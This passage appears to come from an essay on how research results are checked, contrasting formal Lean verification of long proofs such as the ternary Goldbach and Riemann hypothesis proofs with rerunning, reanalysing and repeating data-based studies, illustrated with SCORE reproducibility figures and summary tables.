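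In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had some problems, which Helfgott believed he had fixed, but it eventually grew to more than 500 pages. For years, other mathematicians had to decide how much to trust a long proof with no known remaining error. A formal verification settled the matter in November 2026.

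The hardest test so far came the same month, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude. No referee could read a proof that long, but nobody had to. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, as they announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, used separate computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. Mistranslation is an unusually small worry here because Mathlib already contained a short formal statement of the hypothesis, written by people years before the proof existed.

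Mathematicians waited months or years for referees to finish checking older proofs of this importance. The wait for the Riemann hypothesis proof was one day, and the result was better evidence than years without an objection would have been.

### Rerunning, reanalysing and repeating

A drug trial has no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel. People who check data-based research often use the word "reproduce" for three different things.

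Suppose a trial reports that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points. The easiest check is to rerun the authors' code on their data. If it prints 3, someone mistyped the result or published the wrong files. If it prints 8, the number in the paper comes from those files, but the code will also print 8 if a formula selects the wrong patients or the authors invented the data.

A second team can instead reanalyse the data with its own code. That should expose the bad formula, and it may show that the 8 depends on one debatable choice, such as leaving out patients who missed an appointment. A careful analyst might also notice signs of invented data, as Carlisle did with the patient records at *Anaesthesia*. But if the drug seemed to work only by chance, an honest reanalysis will find the same chance result in the data.

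The third option is to repeat the study with new patients. Only this option can expose a chance result, and it can also expose invented data if the drug has no real effect. It can't reveal a fault that both studies share, such as a blood-pressure monitor that reads low after the patient takes the drug. A successful repeat also doesn't prove that the original data were real, because someone who invents data can guess the right result.

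SCORE, a large project that the Center for Open Science coordinated with US defence funding, tried all three kinds of check on papers in the social and behavioural sciences published from 2009 to 2018:

| Check | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original analysis again, on the original data | 143 | 54% gave exactly the published result, and 74% came at least close |
| New analyses by independent teams, on the original data | 100 | 34% of the analyses gave nearly the same effect size, and 74% the same conclusion |
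| A new study with new data | 164 | About half found the original effect again |

Olivia Miske led the first part, Balazs Aczel the second and Andrew Tyner the third. The percentages come from different sets of papers, so the gaps between them don't measure how many additional errors each check finds. The most important figure for unflagged papers, which isn't in the table, is that Miske and colleagues could get the data for only 24% of the 600 papers they started with. They could not check the other 456, and in a correction record those papers look the same as the ones that passed.

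A rerun can also succeed despite serious problems, as it did for some of the economics and political science articles with coding errors. In the July 2026 audit of ICML papers, AI agents caught a paper that misstated how much of its model had been trained. Running the released model wouldn't have exposed this. The agents had to compare the files with what the paper said about them. AI agents make such comparisons practical for thousands of papers, although people still need to confirm what the agents report.

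### Why a failed rerun doesn't prove an error

Code stops working for many reasons unrelated to the research. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) reran 10,388 notebooks (files that combine code with its output) after installing the software that each one listed. Of these, 9,185 crashed, often because a file or a software package was missing. The other 1,203 ran to the end, and 879 of them gave the same results as before.

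A packaging fault, such as a missing file, stops a reader from checking a result but is very weak evidence about whether the result is right. Suppose 20% of papers are wrong, and the code fails for 50% of the wrong papers and 40% of the sound ones. A failed rerun then raises the probability that a paper is wrong from 20% to about 24%, and a successful one lowers it to about 17%. Both changes are small because careful researchers often package their code badly too.

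Finding a different number in a rerun is stronger evidence of an error than a crash is, but the difference still needs an explanation. Some analyses use random numbers and give slightly different answers each time. A newer version of a statistics package may handle missing values differently. The ICML experiments that relied on since-withdrawn AI models can no longer be rerun, however careful the original authors were.

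The same caution applies to the other two checks. Two-thirds of the new analyses in SCORE did not match the original effect size, but many of those teams had made different, equally defensible choices. If a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, one in ten true findings will still fail to replicate. More will fail if the original study exaggerated the effect and the new study was too small as a result.

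A useful audit therefore records where each attempt stopped. "No data", "code crashed", "ran but gave a different number" and "found the mistake in line 40" are different results, and only the last identifies an error. An audit that groups them all under "failed to reproduce" repeats the problem with the yes/no column, but this time it wrongly marks sound papers as bad.

The table sets out what a reader can conclude when a paper passes each kind of check.

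| Check | What passing it certifies | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof with only the standard axioms | The formal statement is true | Whether that statement is the theorem in the paper |
| A specialist also matches the Lean statement and its definitions to the paper | The paper's theorem is true | The paper's own proof and lemmas |
| A specialist also matches every lemma and step | The written argument works | Whether the theorem is of any use |
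| Someone reruns the authors' code on their data | The published numbers come from those files | Coding mistakes, debatable choices, invented data, chance |
| Someone compares the paper with its code and logs | The authors did what they describe | Whether the method was sound and the raw data genuine |
| Another team reanalyses the data | The result doesn't depend on one team's code or choices | Most invented data, chance, outcomes the authors left out |
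| Another team repeats the study | The effect appears in new data | Faults that both studies share, and whether the first team's data were real |
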